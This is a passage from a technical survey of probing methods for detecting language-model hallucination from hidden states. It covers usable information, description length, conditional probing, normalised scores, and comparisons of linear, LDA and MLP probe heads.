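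A better reply is to replace mutual information with a different quantity. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, use the example of an encrypted message. It has the same mutual information with the enemy's plans as the decrypted version, because unlimited computation could break the code, but it is useless to anyone who can't. They therefore define information relative to a predictive family $\mathcal{V}$, the set of predictors available:

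$$H_{\mathcal{V}}(y \mid h) = \inf_{f \in \mathcal{V}} \mathbb{E}\big[-\log_2 f[h](y)\big], \qquad I_{\mathcal{V}}(h \to y) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(y \mid \varnothing) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(y \mid h)$$

The left-hand formula is the lowest average loss that predictors in $\mathcal{V}$ can approach. The right-hand formula is usable information, the amount by which access to $h$ reduces that loss, where $\varnothing$ means no input. If $\mathcal{V}$ contains every possible function, usable information equals mutual information.

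For example, suppose the four Paris sentences are equally common and the hidden state holds the same two numbers as before, for the match with a fact and the presence of "not". A linear probe can do no better than answer 50% every time, so its loss is 1 bit and the usable information is zero. For a small neural network, the usable information is 1 bit. If a later layer of the language model adds a third number that combines the two, the usable information is also 1 bit for the linear probe. The mutual information is 1 bit in all three cases.

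Processing can thus create usable information, as one would hope a language model's layers do. Pimentel and Cotterell (2021), in *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing*, later reached a similar position by measuring what a learner can extract from limited data. The data-processing inequality doesn't hold for their measure either, and they note that with unlimited data and computation, there would be no reason to use a pre-trained model.

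Under this definition, a claim that hidden states contain information about truth is incomplete unless the family of probes is specified. The definition provides no way to choose that family. It also doesn't account for the number of labels needed to find the best probe in the family, so a rule that takes a million examples to learn counts as much as one that takes fifty.

### Description length: charging for labels

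Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, make the number of labels part of the score. They imagine that Alice has a set of hidden states with their labels, Bob has only the hidden states, and Alice wants to send him the labels in as few bits as possible. If both have a probe that assigns probability $p$ to the correct label, sending that label takes $-\log_2 p$ bits. But Bob doesn't start with a trained probe, so the total must also account for the bits needed to get him one.

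In the online version, Alice sends the first $t_1$ labels without a probe. Both sides train the same probe on those labels, use it to encode the next block, retrain on everything sent so far, and continue. With $K$ possible labels and $\theta_i$ the probe trained on the first $t_i$ examples, the total is

$$L = t_1 \log_2 K - \sum_{i=1}^{S-1}\;\sum_{j=t_i+1}^{t_{i+1}} \log_2 p_{\theta_i}(y_j \mid h_j)$$

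Suppose 1,000 true-or-false labels are split into blocks of 100, 300 and 600. The first block takes 100 bits to encode. A probe that finds a clear pattern early might need 0.3 bits per label for the next block and 0.2 for the last, a total of 100 + 90 + 120 = 310 bits. A probe that learns slowly might need 0.9 and then 0.5 bits per label, a total of 670. Even if the two probes were equally accurate after training on all 1,000 labels, their description lengths would differ.

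Voita and Titov applied this to Hewitt and Liang's tagging task and its control task, using an MLP with two hidden layers of 1,000 units. Layer 0 is ELMo's word vectors before any context.

| ELMo layer | Accuracy: real tags | Accuracy: control | Kilobits: real tags | Kilobits: control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.7 | 96.3 | 173 | 302 |
| 1 | 97.5 | 91.9 | 96 | 515 |
| 2 | 97.3 | 89.4 | 115 | 717 |

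On layer 0, the probe was more accurate on random tags than on real ones, but it needed far more bits to encode the random ones. Voita and Titov tried ten probe designs on that layer. Ranking the two tasks by accuracy gave the wrong order for eight of the designs, while ranking them by description length gave the right order for all ten.

They also tried a variational code, which includes the bits needed to describe the probe's weights and removes units that add more bits than they save. On layer 1, it cut the two hidden layers to 55 and 35 units for real tags, but only to 272 and 260 for random ones. The variational and online codes gave broadly consistent results, and the online code is easier to use because it needs only ordinary training on growing portions of the data.

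Ranking representations by description length has a weakness, which is that the ranking can depend on the size of the dataset. Whitney, Song and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating representations by the complexity of learning low-loss predictors*, found that ELMo's layer 0 had the shortest description length with 461 labelled words, but layer 1 had the shortest with 474,838. They suggest fixing a target loss and counting the labels needed to reach it. For a loss of 0.1, layer 1 needed about 238,000 labels and layer 2 about 475,000, while layer 0 never reached it.

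Description length has a more basic limitation for hallucination probes. It penalises patterns that take many labels to learn, but a probe may need very few to learn a shortcut such as the length of a citation's title. A short code shows that the hidden states have a strong regularity related to the labels, but that regularity may not be truth.

### Conditional probing: adding hidden states to a baseline

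One way to deal with a known shortcut is to give it to the probe. The usual method trains one probe on the hidden states and another on a baseline, such as features of the wording, and subtracts the scores. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, point out that this fails when the two hold different parts of the answer. They train one probe on the baseline $B$ joined to the hidden state, and another on $B$ joined to a vector of zeros:

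$$\text{Perf}([B;h]) - \text{Perf}([B;\mathbf{0}])$$

If performance means negative cross-entropy loss, the difference estimates the usable information that $h$ adds to $B$.

For example, take 100 citations and 100 dates, half of each hallucinated. Suppose the wording shows which citations are fake but nothing about the dates, and the hidden states show which dates are wrong but nothing about the citations. A probe trained on either input alone gets all of one kind right and half of the other, so it scores 75%. Subtracting the wording probe's score from the hidden-state probe's gives zero, which suggests that the hidden states add nothing. But a probe trained on both inputs scores 100%, which is 25 points more than wording alone, and conditional probing counts those 25 points as the hidden states' contribution.

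The correction can be large on real data. Hewitt and colleagues used a linear probe to predict coarse parts of speech from ELMo. When they subtracted the word-vector baseline, layer 1 showed a gain of 0.20 bits and layer 2 a gain of 0.16. Conditional probing gave gains of 0.22 and 0.20, so about half of the gap between the layers had come from layer 2 losing information that the word vectors already supplied.

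The result depends on what the baseline includes and how well the probe can use it. A shortcut missing from $B$ still counts in favour of the hidden states.

### Floors and ceilings

Conditional probing gives an amount of information but no indication of how much was available. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, places a probe's score between two reference points. The floor is the score reachable from a restricted set of inputs, chosen in advance, and the ceiling is the score reachable from the full input. The normalised score is

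$$U = \frac{\text{score} - \text{floor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{floor}}$$

Garg calls the denominator the headroom. With a ceiling of 1, a probe with an accuracy of 0.85 has a normalised score of 0.63 if the floor is 0.60, but only 0.25 if the floor is 0.80.

Garg tested the idea on small transformers that had to combine the results of simulated studies, where both reference points can be computed exactly. On a new kind of data, the probe's score ($R^2$, the share of variance it explains) fell from 0.64 to 0.40, but the ceiling also fell, from 0.82 to 0.47, because the new data contained less of the information the model needed. The normalised score rose from 0.78 to 0.82. The gain from conditional probing fell from 0.58 to 0.31. Taken alone, either this drop or the drop in $R^2$ would have suggested that the model's states had got worse.

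Garg then re-examined published truth probes. Marks and Tegmark had reported in 2023 that a linear direction in Llama 2's hidden states separates true statements from false ones, and that it often generalizes to other kinds of statement. Garg computed floors by training classifiers on word and character sequences from the same statements. By the data-processing argument, the wording already contains everything an ideal predictor needs, so the floor measures only what these classifiers can learn from the probe's own training data.

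Within a single dataset, most floors were close to chance, such as 0.46 for statements about cities and 0.53 for statements about companies. For statements that one number is larger or smaller than another, the floors were 0.99 and 0.97. A high probe score on those statements is therefore little evidence about the language model. Training on one dataset and testing on another gives more informative results.

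| Training statements | Test statements | Floor | Probe, 13B model | Probe, 70B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger and smaller numbers | Spanish–English translations | 0.49 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Cities, with and without "not" | Translations with "not" | 0.50 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| Cities | Cities with "not" | 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.37 |
| Larger numbers | Smaller numbers | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.55 |

In the top two rows, the normalised scores range from 0.92 to 0.98. Patterns of wording in the training statements don't help on the test statements, so the probes must be using something the language model supplies. This could be truth or something that usually goes with truth, such as how familiar a statement is.

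Garg doesn't normalise the bottom two rows, because their floors are far below chance. A phrase such as "than ninety" suggests that a claim about a larger number is false and one about a smaller number true, so a classifier that relies on it gives the new statements the wrong labels. With a floor of 0, the formula would give the 70B probe a score of 0.55, as if it had recovered more than half of the headroom, although it barely beat chance. In such cases Garg compares the raw scores with the floor and with chance.

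Normalised scores are also unreliable when there is little room between the floor and the ceiling. Garg looked at probes for a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status in conversations where the wording alone gave accuracies of 0.92 to 0.98. Differences of a few points in accuracy gave normalised scores from 0.27 to −1.17. For truth, the ceiling is hard to estimate because the facts aren't in the probe's training data, so Garg sets it to 1. That makes positive scores too low if the labels contain errors, while a better text classifier could raise the floor and lower the scores. The normalised scores for truth are therefore approximate.

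Conclusions about what a probe adds can depend on the baseline it is compared with. In *Knowing Without Naming* (2026), probes on hidden states predicted a language model's failures with an AUROC of 0.58 to 0.72. Simple features such as word frequency and length gave 0.60 to 0.61 in English and 0.73 to 0.75 in Chinese. The average failure rate of five other models on the same item gave 0.86 to 0.93, so the probes probably detected mostly how hard an item was for any model.

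### When control tasks and random weights disagree

Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022), in *Probing via Prompting*, raise the practical objection that selectivity can contradict another standard check. They compared ordinary probes on GPT-2 with a method that has no separate head. It instead trains a prefix, a set of vectors placed before the input, so that GPT-2 itself outputs the part of speech. They then repeated the tagging task on a GPT-2 with random weights, where a good score would have to come from the probe's own learning.

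| Method | Real tags | Control tags | Selectivity | Real tags, random weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained prefix | 94.28 | 74.48 | 19.80 | 13.14 |
| MLP probe | 94.01 | 69.58 | 24.43 | 47.89 |
| Linear probe | 89.56 | 48.75 | 40.81 | 38.84 |

The prefix is the worst of the three on selectivity but the best on the random-weights test, where its accuracy of 13.14% is hardly above the 12.58% that comes from always guessing the most common tag. Li and colleagues prefer the random-weights test. They found that accuracy on the control tags also dropped sharply with random weights, to 7.66% for the prefix, so a control score reflects the hidden states as well as the probe.

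Their evidence shows that a control score doesn't measure the probe alone. But GPT-2 can't have contained the random tags, so the prefix must have learned them, well enough to get 74% right. A more natural reading is that the prefix learns new tasks well when it can use a trained model's computations and badly when the model's weights are random. Li and colleagues suggest something similar, and note that other researchers treat prefixes as a kind of adapter. An adapter probe could then do badly on a random model and still learn a great deal from its labels on a trained one.

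### When training changes the hidden states

Every measure in this section works for an MLP head on a frozen model, because the hidden states stay the same while the head varies. With an adapter probe, training on the labels also changes the hidden states, so each measure needs some adjustment.

| Measure | MLP head | Adapter probe |
|---|---|---|
| Usable information | The input is the hidden state, and the family is all heads of that design | The input is the text, and the family is every model the adapters and head can produce |
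| Online description length | Retrain the head on each portion of the labels | Retrain the adapters and the head on each portion |
| Conditional probing | Join the baseline to the hidden state | Join the baseline to the altered hidden state |
| Floor and ceiling | The score describes the frozen model and the head | The score describes the model after training |

The change of input matters most, because an adapter probe measures the information that a trainable language model can use from the text, rather than what the original hidden states held. A fine-tuned language model can still count as a predictive family, as *Data Checklist* (2024) notes for models with no frozen parameters. An adapter probe also meets Xu and colleagues' main condition, that a predictor must be able to ignore its input, because setting the head's weights to zero makes its output constant.

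Conditional probing could come closer if it used the original hidden state $h$ as the baseline and then added the altered state $\tilde{h}$. The difference in performance would measure what the adapters contribute beyond what a linear head can already extract from $h$. It still wouldn't show whether that information came from elsewhere in the model or from the labels used in training.

*Low-Complexity Probing via Finding Subnetworks* (Cao, Sanh and Rush, 2021) provides some evidence on this by comparing an MLP probe on BERT with two methods that change the model. One keeps the weights' values fixed and learns a small head and which neurons to switch off. The other is full fine-tuning. The scores below are for finding each word's grammatical parent and the relation between the two words.

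| Method | Pre-trained BERT | All weights random |
|---|---|---|
| MLP probe, one hidden layer | 76.65 | 42.81 |
| Switching off neurons | 86.86 | 39.84 |
| Full fine-tuning | 89.93 | 74.48 |

Switching off neurons scored 10 points higher than the MLP probe on the trained model and slightly lower on the random one. Changing the hidden states can therefore reveal more of what a model already has without making the task much easier to learn from scratch. Full fine-tuning gained only 3 more points on the trained model but nearly 35 on the random one, so it can learn most of the task from labels alone.

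Cao and colleagues didn't test low-rank adapters, which resemble both methods. Adapters keep the original weights, but they add new computations as well as suppressing old ones. How much they learn from labels probably depends on their rank and the amount of training data. The prefix results are a reason to test this with a control task on the trained model, since adapters may fail on random weights only because they have nothing useful to adapt.

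## What a linear probe can read

A label is linearly decodable from a set of hidden states if some weighted sum of their values predicts it better than chance on new examples. A researcher has only the weights that one fitting method found from one set of labels, and with four thousand weights and a few thousand labelled answers, these can be far from the best ones. A low score from a linear probe may therefore mean either that the hidden states hold little linear information about hallucination or that the method found bad weights. In the second case, a small neural network can beat the linear probe even if it uses only linear information.

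### Three ways of choosing the weights

The simplest method subtracts the average hidden state of the correct items, $\mu_0$, from that of the hallucinated items, $\mu_1$:

$$\delta = \mu_1 - \mu_0$$

This is the mean-shift direction. It takes no account of how much the states vary within each class.

Linear discriminant analysis (LDA) corrects for that variation. It uses the within-class covariance matrix $\Sigma_W$, which records how strongly each pair of numbers varies together among items with the same label, and sets

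$$w = \Sigma_W^{-1}\,\delta$$

Multiplying by the inverse gives less weight to directions in which items of the same class vary widely. Sadeghi and Becker (2026) note in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* that if both classes are Gaussian with the same covariance, no other score, linear or nonlinear, has a higher AUROC than this one.

L2-regularised logistic regression doesn't compute a covariance matrix. It searches for the weights that minimise the cross-entropy loss plus a penalty on their size:

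$$\sum_i \mathrm{BCE}\big(y_i, \sigma(w \cdot h_i + b)\big) + \frac{1}{2C}\lVert w \rVert^2$$

A smaller $C$ means a stronger penalty. The default in scikit-learn, a widely used software library, is $C = 1$.

A small example shows why the methods disagree. Suppose a hidden state has only two numbers. A hallucination raises the first by 1 on average and doesn't affect the second. The obscurity of the topic shifts both numbers by the same amount, which varies from item to item with variance 0.8 and is unrelated to whether the item is hallucinated. Each number also has its own noise, with variance 0.2. Then

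$$\delta = \begin{pmatrix}1\\0\end{pmatrix}, \qquad \Sigma_W = \begin{pmatrix}1 & 0.8\\0.8 & 1\end{pmatrix}$$

The difference of means uses only the first number. If all the variation is Gaussian, its AUROC is 0.76. The second number has an AUROC of 0.5 by itself, but it measures the topic's obscurity, which is the main source of noise in the first number. LDA gives weights proportional to $(1, -0.8)$, which subtracts most of the topic's effect and raises the AUROC to 0.88. If the two numbers were uncorrelated, both methods would use only the first.

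In the example, a hallucination moves the hidden state along $(1, 0)$, but LDA's direction is tilted away from this to avoid interference from the topic. Logistic regression tilts in a similar way. A researcher who wants to know how a model represents truth may therefore prefer the difference of means, even though it detects errors less well. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, describe a similar case and also favour the difference of means. They found that difference-of-means directions influenced the model's outputs more than directions from other probes. Sadeghi and Becker later tested a range of directions between the two extremes on three models. In 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept, the direction that changed the model's behaviour most was closer to the difference of means than the direction that detected the concept best. A probe direction may thus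 detect truth well without being the one the model uses.

The penalty in logistic regression moves the probe between these extremes. When the penalty is very strong, the weights stay near zero and the probe gives every item almost the same probability. The gradient of the loss is then proportional to $\delta$, so the weights point along the difference of means. As the penalty weakens, the weights approach LDA's direction if there is plenty of Gaussian data. If there are fewer examples than dimensions, they approach the direction that leaves the widest gap between the two classes in the training data, and much of that gap may be due to chance.

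### Estimating a covariance matrix

The example favored LDA because the covariance matrix was known. In practice it must be estimated, and for hidden states of 4,096 numbers it has about 8.4 million distinct entries. If there are fewer training examples than dimensions, examples of the same class don't vary at all in some directions, so the estimated matrix has no inverse. Even when an inverse exists, LDA in effect divides by the variance in each direction, so a direction that happens to vary little in the training sample can get a very large weight.

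The usual remedy is shrinkage, which pulls the estimated matrix towards one with equal variance in every direction. Up to scale, the result is

$$w_\lambda = (\Sigma_W + \lambda I)^{-1}\,\delta$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix. A large $\lambda$ gives the difference of means and a small one gives something close to LDA. In the two-number example, $\lambda = 1$ gives weights proportional to $(1, -0.4)$ and an AUROC of 0.84. Shrinkage hurts there because the matrix was exact. With an estimated matrix it usually helps, since it limits the weight that an accidentally small variance can produce.

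Estimation error also makes the fitted direction unstable. *Concept Direction Reliability Across Languages with Different Tokenizer Fertility* (2026) compares directions fitted on two halves of the same data by the cosine between them (1 if identical, 0 if perpendicular). In one model's states for English text, the cosine was 0.858 for the difference of means and 0.516 for logistic regression. The concepts in that study were unrelated to hallucination, but the result is a reason to be cautious about interpreting the individual weights of a trained probe.

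### How far one direction goes

Lee, Seo and Lim (2026), in *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, applied all these methods to hallucination detection. They probed Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B on TruthfulQA (4,135 items), whose questions invite common misconceptions, and on two collections of dialogue replies, HaluEval-Dialogue (20,000 items) and FaithDial (5,848 items). The datasets supply both the correct and the hallucinated answers, so this is the paired-example setting. The probes read the last token's hidden state at whichever layer worked best for that model and dataset. The table gives AUROC on held-out data, averaged over the nine model-dataset combinations.

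| Classifier | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Mean-shift direction alone | 0.834 |
| Mean shift plus four other directions | 0.891 |
| LDA with shrinkage | 0.920 |
| Logistic regression, no penalty | 0.928 |
| Logistic regression, L2 penalty | 0.952 |
| MLP with 256 hidden units | 0.952 |

When ranking a hallucinated item against a correct one, the mean-shift direction gets the order wrong for 16.6% of pairs, compared with only 4.8% for regularised logistic regression. By this measure, the single direction is a rather poor substitute for the full probe. Lee and colleagues describe the signal as "overwhelmingly dominated" by a single mean shift, and whether that is fair depends on what "dominated" means.

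Even when two classes differ only by a mean shift, the direction of that shift may not be the best one to read. In the two-number example, LDA improved on it by cancelling noise. LDA uses only the two class means and a shared covariance matrix, and with shrinkage it closes 73% of the gap between 0.834 and 0.952. Most of what the single direction misses can therefore be recovered without assuming that the classes differ in any other way. Lee and colleagues suggest that the remaining 0.032 may come from non-Gaussian structure, or from the penalty suppressing unhelpful features. In either case, logistic regression recovers the remainder with a weighted sum, so it is not evidence for nonlinear heads.

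Low-variance directions can make a probe much worse. In one of their experiments, rescaling the hidden states so that every direction had the same variance, before fitting the same regularised probe, lowered AUROC from 0.952 to 0.790. Rescaling loses no information when the covariance matrix is invertible, but it amplifies noise in directions that previously had too little variance to affect the probe much.

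Lee and colleagues also argue that the two classes have nearly the same covariance, because the 20 largest variances in one class correlate at 0.96 or more with those in the other. This is weak evidence, since a high correlation is expected when both lists are sorted from largest to smallest, and two classes can have the same variances but spread out in different directions.

Some baselines vary between experiments in the paper. Unregularised logistic regression scores 0.928 in the main decomposition and 0.950 in an analysis of individual neurons. On TruthfulQA, a difference-of-means method scores 0.893 in a comparison of subspaces, but the mean-shift direction scores about 0.82 elsewhere. The paper doesn't explain either discrepancy. Both are large enough to affect how much the penalty or the other directions seem to add.

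In *The Confidence Manifold*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern on TruthfulQA with 11 models, from 124 million to 14 billion parameters. The difference of means reached an AUROC of 0.72 to 0.91, and a regularised linear probe reached 0.80 to 0.97. They then used the labels to find a subspace of two to eight dimensions, where choosing the nearer class mean did about as well as the trained probe. Nearest-neighbour classifiers and other nonlinear methods also came within 0.02 of the probe. Giving each class two or three centres instead of one lowered scores by 1.3 to 2.4 points, which suggests that hallucinated answers form one cluster rather than several. They kept all answers to a question on the same side of the train-test split, so no test question appeared in the training data.

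### Regularisation and the gain from a neural network

In Lee and colleagues' comparison, the MLP and regularised logistic regression differed by at most 0.002 in all nine conditions. Another experiment, on instruction-tuned versions of the models, shows how easily the MLP could have appeared better.

| Head, at the best layer | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Logistic regression, $C = 1$ | 0.935 |
| MLP | 0.950 |
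| Logistic regression, $C = 0.001$ | 0.957 |

A linear baseline needs as much tuning as the nonlinear head it is meant to test. With a stronger penalty than the default, the linear probe scores 0.007 higher than the nonlinear head. With the default penalty, it scores 0.015 lower, which might lead a researcher to conclude that some of the information about hallucination is nonlinear. On the base models, the regularised linear probe scored 0.952, compared with 0.919 for SAPLMA, Azaria and Mitchell's earlier network.

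*Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (Aiersilan, 2026) reports the same near-tie between a linear probe and an MLP for three instruction-tuned models compressed to 4 bits per weight. The MLP had two hidden layers, of 256 and 64 units. The study used four datasets containing both correct and hallucinated answers. The two probes' AUROCs differed by at most 0.005 in ten of the 12 combinations of model and dataset, and by at most 0.01 in the other two.

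This result is less informative than it sounds because many of the scores were close to 1, where neither head could score much higher than the other. On HaluEval, for instance, every linear and MLP probe scored 0.997 or 0.998. Scores were lower on TruthfulQA, at 0.904 to 0.915 for linear probes and 0.908 to 0.925 for MLPs. But each dataset had only 400 items, with 280 used for training and 80 for testing. With 80 balanced test items, an AUROC near 0.91 has a standard error of about 0.03. Aiersilan also picked the best layer separately for each head. The experiment rules out a large nonlinear advantage on these datasets, but a network trained on 280 examples could easily fail to show a small one.

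Lee and colleagues also tested twelve more elaborate designs, none of which improved on regularised logistic regression. The best of the eleven scored within a single dataset reached 0.890. The twelfth has no such score because it aligns the hidden states of two datasets. Several designs replaced the hidden state with a short summary, such as 12 numbers describing how its length changes from layer to layer (0.773), so their lower scores are unsurprising. Another probe read hidden states from three layers joined together, which gave it three times as many inputs as an ordinary linear probe, and scored 0.870. Its fixed choice of layers may explain part of the loss, and the extra weights probably account for some of the rest. Averaging five separate probes, each on a well-chosen layer, scored 0.954, slightly better than the best single layer.

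### Restricting a linear head further

If a linear probe has too many weights for its data, another option is to give it fewer. In *Grounding Probes*, Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski (2026) did this on RAGTruth, a dataset of answers that six language models wrote from supplied documents. The probe reads a separate language model, the observer, which processes the documents, the question and the finished answer without generating any text. One probe can therefore check answers from any model, including models whose internals are private.

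The design has four steps. It averages the observer's hidden states over the tokens of the answer, at a layer near the middle, and rescales each number to have mean 0 and variance 1. It then projects the result onto 512 principal components, the directions in which the training states vary most, and fits logistic regression to those 512 values. All of this is still linear. With $S$ the diagonal matrix of standard deviations and $P$ the matrix whose columns are the principal components, the final probe multiplies the averaged hidden state by

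$$\tilde{w} = S^{-1} P w$$

plus a constant. The projection leaves 513 parameters to fit, where an unrestricted probe on the largest observer has 5,121.

The researchers trained on 15,090 answers and tested on 2,700. Both columns of scores below use the default penalty, $C = 1$.

| Observer | Numbers per state | All dimensions | 512 components |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 2,048 | 0.851 | 0.879 |
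| Qwen2.5 7B | 3,584 | 0.810 | 0.884 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 5,120 | 0.801 | 0.894 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4,096 | 0.786 | 0.888 |

Without the projection, larger Qwen models appear to hold less information than smaller ones about whether an answer is grounded in its documents, but the order reverses when the projection is used. The unrestricted probe on the 14-billion-parameter model had an AUROC of 0.9995 on its training data, so it had nearly memorised that data.

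Principal components are computed without the labels, so the projection could discard a useful direction with little variance. Keeping all dimensions and tuning the penalty instead gave 0.886 to 0.900, slightly better than the projection for every observer. Rathmayr and colleagues kept the projection because it needs no tuning and the difference was within a margin they had set beforehand. They conclude that the probe's capacity needs some limit, which either the projection or the penalty can provide.

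Rathmayr and colleagues also asked each observer directly whether any part of the answer lacked support, and used its probability of answering yes as the score. AUROC ranged from 0.418 to 0.728, at least 0.166 lower than the probe on the same observer. They take this as evidence that the hidden state carries information missing from the model's stated verdict. The comparison is uneven because the probe had learned from 15,090 human-labelled answers, while the observer had a single untuned prompt with no examples. Some of the gap may come from the probe having learned what RAGTruth's annotators count as unsupported. The experiment didn't test whether a nonlinear head would have done better.

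### What happens when the mean shift is removed

Lee and colleagues' most striking claim is that removing the mean-shift direction "collapses detection to chance". They projected $\delta$ out of the hidden states,

$$h' = h - \frac{h \cdot \delta}{\lVert\delta\rVert^2}\,\delta$$

and AUROC fell to 0.499. They conclude that the direction is necessary for detection. But the classifier was evidently logistic regression, since the caption to these results names its unregularised form, and logistic regression has to fail here whatever the data are like.

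*LEACE* (2023), a paper on removing concepts from hidden states, proves that no linear head can beat a constant score when the two classes have the same mean, as they do after the projection. A linear head's average score over a class equals its score at the class mean, so the average score is the same for both classes. Cross-entropy is convex in the score, so the average loss over a class is never lower than the loss at the average score. Replacing every score with the common average therefore can't increase the loss. *LEACE* also proves the converse, that the means must be equal if no linear head can beat a constant score.

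He, Li and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Erasing the Wrong Thing* that logistic regression fitted to its optimum on data whose class means are equal gives every item the same score, so its AUROC there is exactly 0.5. On new data the result can differ slightly, because the means of a new sample won't be exactly equal. Lee and colleagues' nine scores ranged from 0.490 to 0.506. They computed $\delta$ inside each training fold to avoid an artefact, but this also guarantees that the probe has nothing to learn from its training data.

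The fall to chance doesn't measure how much of the signal lay along the removed direction either. In the two-number example, removing $\delta$ deletes the first number and leaves the second, and AUROC drops from 0.88 to 0.5. If the topic instead accounts for 99% of the variance in the first number, the difference of means still scores 0.76, but LDA cancels nearly all the noise and its AUROC is almost 1. Removing $\delta$ still lowers it to 0.5.

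The probe's collapse when the mean shift is removed doesn't help to show that the signal concerns truth. If hallucinated answers were simply longer, the mean shift would encode length, and removing it would cause the same collapse. Lee and colleagues nevertheless list the collapse among their reasons for thinking that the mean shift isn't an artefact, along with a random-label check that came out at chance.

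*Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) reports a seemingly opposite result. Jiang trained linear probes to read quantities that small models must track, such as how many brackets are open or whether a string contains an odd number of ones. When Jiang removed the probe's direction and trained a new probe on what remained, accuracy returned to its original level. In one model, accuracy was 0.987 before the removal and 0.988 after retraining.

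The results are compatible because Jiang removed the direction of the probe's weights, while Lee and colleagues removed the difference of means. In Jiang's example, a hidden state stores the same label twice, $h = (y, y)$. If the probe reads only the first copy, removing its direction leaves the second copy intact. Removing the difference of means, $(1, 1)$, deletes both. The same happens in the two-number example. A new probe has an AUROC of 0.63 after LDA's direction, $(1, -0.8)$, is removed, and 0.5 after the difference of means, $(1, 0)$, is removed.

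Cho and colleagues also ran an erasure test on correctness labels, and detection again fell to chance. Their probes had worked best in subspaces of two to eight dimensions, so a fall to chance after erasure does not show that the information occupies a single dimension.

A nonlinear head could still succeed where a linear one must fail. Suppose that after the projection, correct items have values of −1 or 1 and hallucinated items have values of −3 or 3. Both classes average zero, so a linear head performs at chance, but a small network can compute the distance from zero and separate them perfectly. Lee and colleagues do not report training an MLP on the projected states, which would have tested for this kind of structure. Their comparison of heads on the full states is only indirect evidence about it.

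Their steering experiment is better evidence that the direction affects the model's answers, because no theorem guarantees its outcome. They added multiples of $\delta$ to one layer of Qwen2.5 7B while it answered TruthfulQA's multiple-choice questions. Accuracy changed by 5.8 percentage points between the two ends of the range, and the results at both ends fell outside those for ten random directions. This was a pilot on one model. The direction also came from TruthfulQA, so it may partly encode what that dataset's correct answers have in common.

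### Answers the model wrote itself

Lee and colleagues limit their conclusions to ready-made answers, since their mean-shift direction failed on answers the model generated itself. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct answered the 817 TruthfulQA questions, giving 447 factual answers and 370 hallucinated ones. The mean-shift direction from the paired examples scored 0.477 on the hidden states of these answers, slightly worse than guessing. The best single-layer probe on the paired examples had scored 0.943. A mean-shift direction computed from the generated answers was almost perpendicular to the original, with a cosine of −0.095.

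One possible explanation is that the original direction partly tracked how unexpected an answer was. Somebody else wrote the wrong answers in the paired data, whereas a model's own errors are text to which it assigned a high probability. This can't be the full explanation, because perplexity, a standard measure of how unexpected a text is, scored only 0.445 to 0.594 on the paired examples.

Mean-shift directions also differ between the paired datasets. Their average cosine similarity was about 0.12 across datasets, compared with 0.85 between two halves of TruthfulQA with different question categories. Lee and colleagues infer that each dataset contains its own type of hallucination, but the two halves of TruthfulQA also share a format and a source, so differences in style between datasets would produce the same pattern. Cho and colleagues found that probes trained on one dataset scored 0.39–0.66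 on others. Training on several datasets together raised the range to 0.73–0.91 for instruction-tuned models of at least a billion parameters.

One direction failed to transfer to generated answers, scoring 0.477, but those answers may still have a linear direction of their own. Lee and colleagues don't report how well a linear probe trained on them would do. Obeso and colleagues trained a linear probe on long generated answers and it reached 0.85, so hallucinations are at least partly linearly decodable there too. A linear head may not capture everything, however. *Neural Probe-Based Hallucination Detection for Large Language Models* reports that MLP heads beat linear ones on individual tokens of generated text.

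## Where small neural-network heads do better

A label is nonlinearly decodable from a set of hidden states if some nonlinear head predicts it better than the best weighted sum. A nonlinear head might beat a linear probe only because the probe was fitted badly, so it helps to start with a case where every weighted sum fails.

### Labels that depend on a match

Suppose a hidden state records two features of a sentence that dates a battle. Feature $a$ is 1 if the battle took place after 1800, and $b$ is 1 if the sentence dates it after 1800. If $a$ and $b$ differ, the date must be wrong. The label $y$, which is 1 when they differ, is the exclusive-or of $a$ and $b$. The four Paris sentences had the same pattern.

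| $a$ | $b$ | $y$ | $\mathrm{ReLU}(a-b)$ | $\mathrm{ReLU}(b-a)$ | Sum of the two units |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A linear head gives each row a score $s(a,b) = w_1 a + w_2 b + c$. Whatever the weights,

$$s(0,0) + s(1,1) = s(0,1) + s(1,0)$$

because both sides equal $w_1 + w_2 + 2c$. To separate the classes, a head would need two negative scores on the left and two positive ones on the right, which is impossible. If the four rows are equally common, every weighted sum has an AUROC of exactly 0.5. A network with two hidden units solves the problem, as the last column shows.

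As with the Paris sentences, the network computes the answer itself, and the hidden state need not contain any verdict on the date.

A language model may also compute such a comparison itself and store the result in a form that a linear head can read. *Compressed Computation* (2025), a study of small networks that compute logical functions, cites an observation by Marks that the exclusive-or of two features is often linearly readable inside models. In the study's toy network, a linear head could read both a single feature and the exclusive-or, but needed weights about 2.4 times as large for the exclusive-or. A strong penalty on weights could therefore prevent a linear head from reading the exclusive-or, and an MLP that read it would then seem to have found something nonlinear.

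A probe's position in the model can also matter. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025) analyses a toy model in which a pair $(x, y)$ is true if $y = g(x)$, so truth again depends on whether two things match. A linear head can separate true pairs from false ones only after layer normalisation, which in this model divides each vector by its length.

### One concept in several directions

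A small network can also improve on a linear head that already works well. Suppose an invented citation raises one number in the hidden state by 3, and a wrong date raises a different number by 3. The two numbers have independent Gaussian noise with variance 1, and the two kinds of error are equally common.

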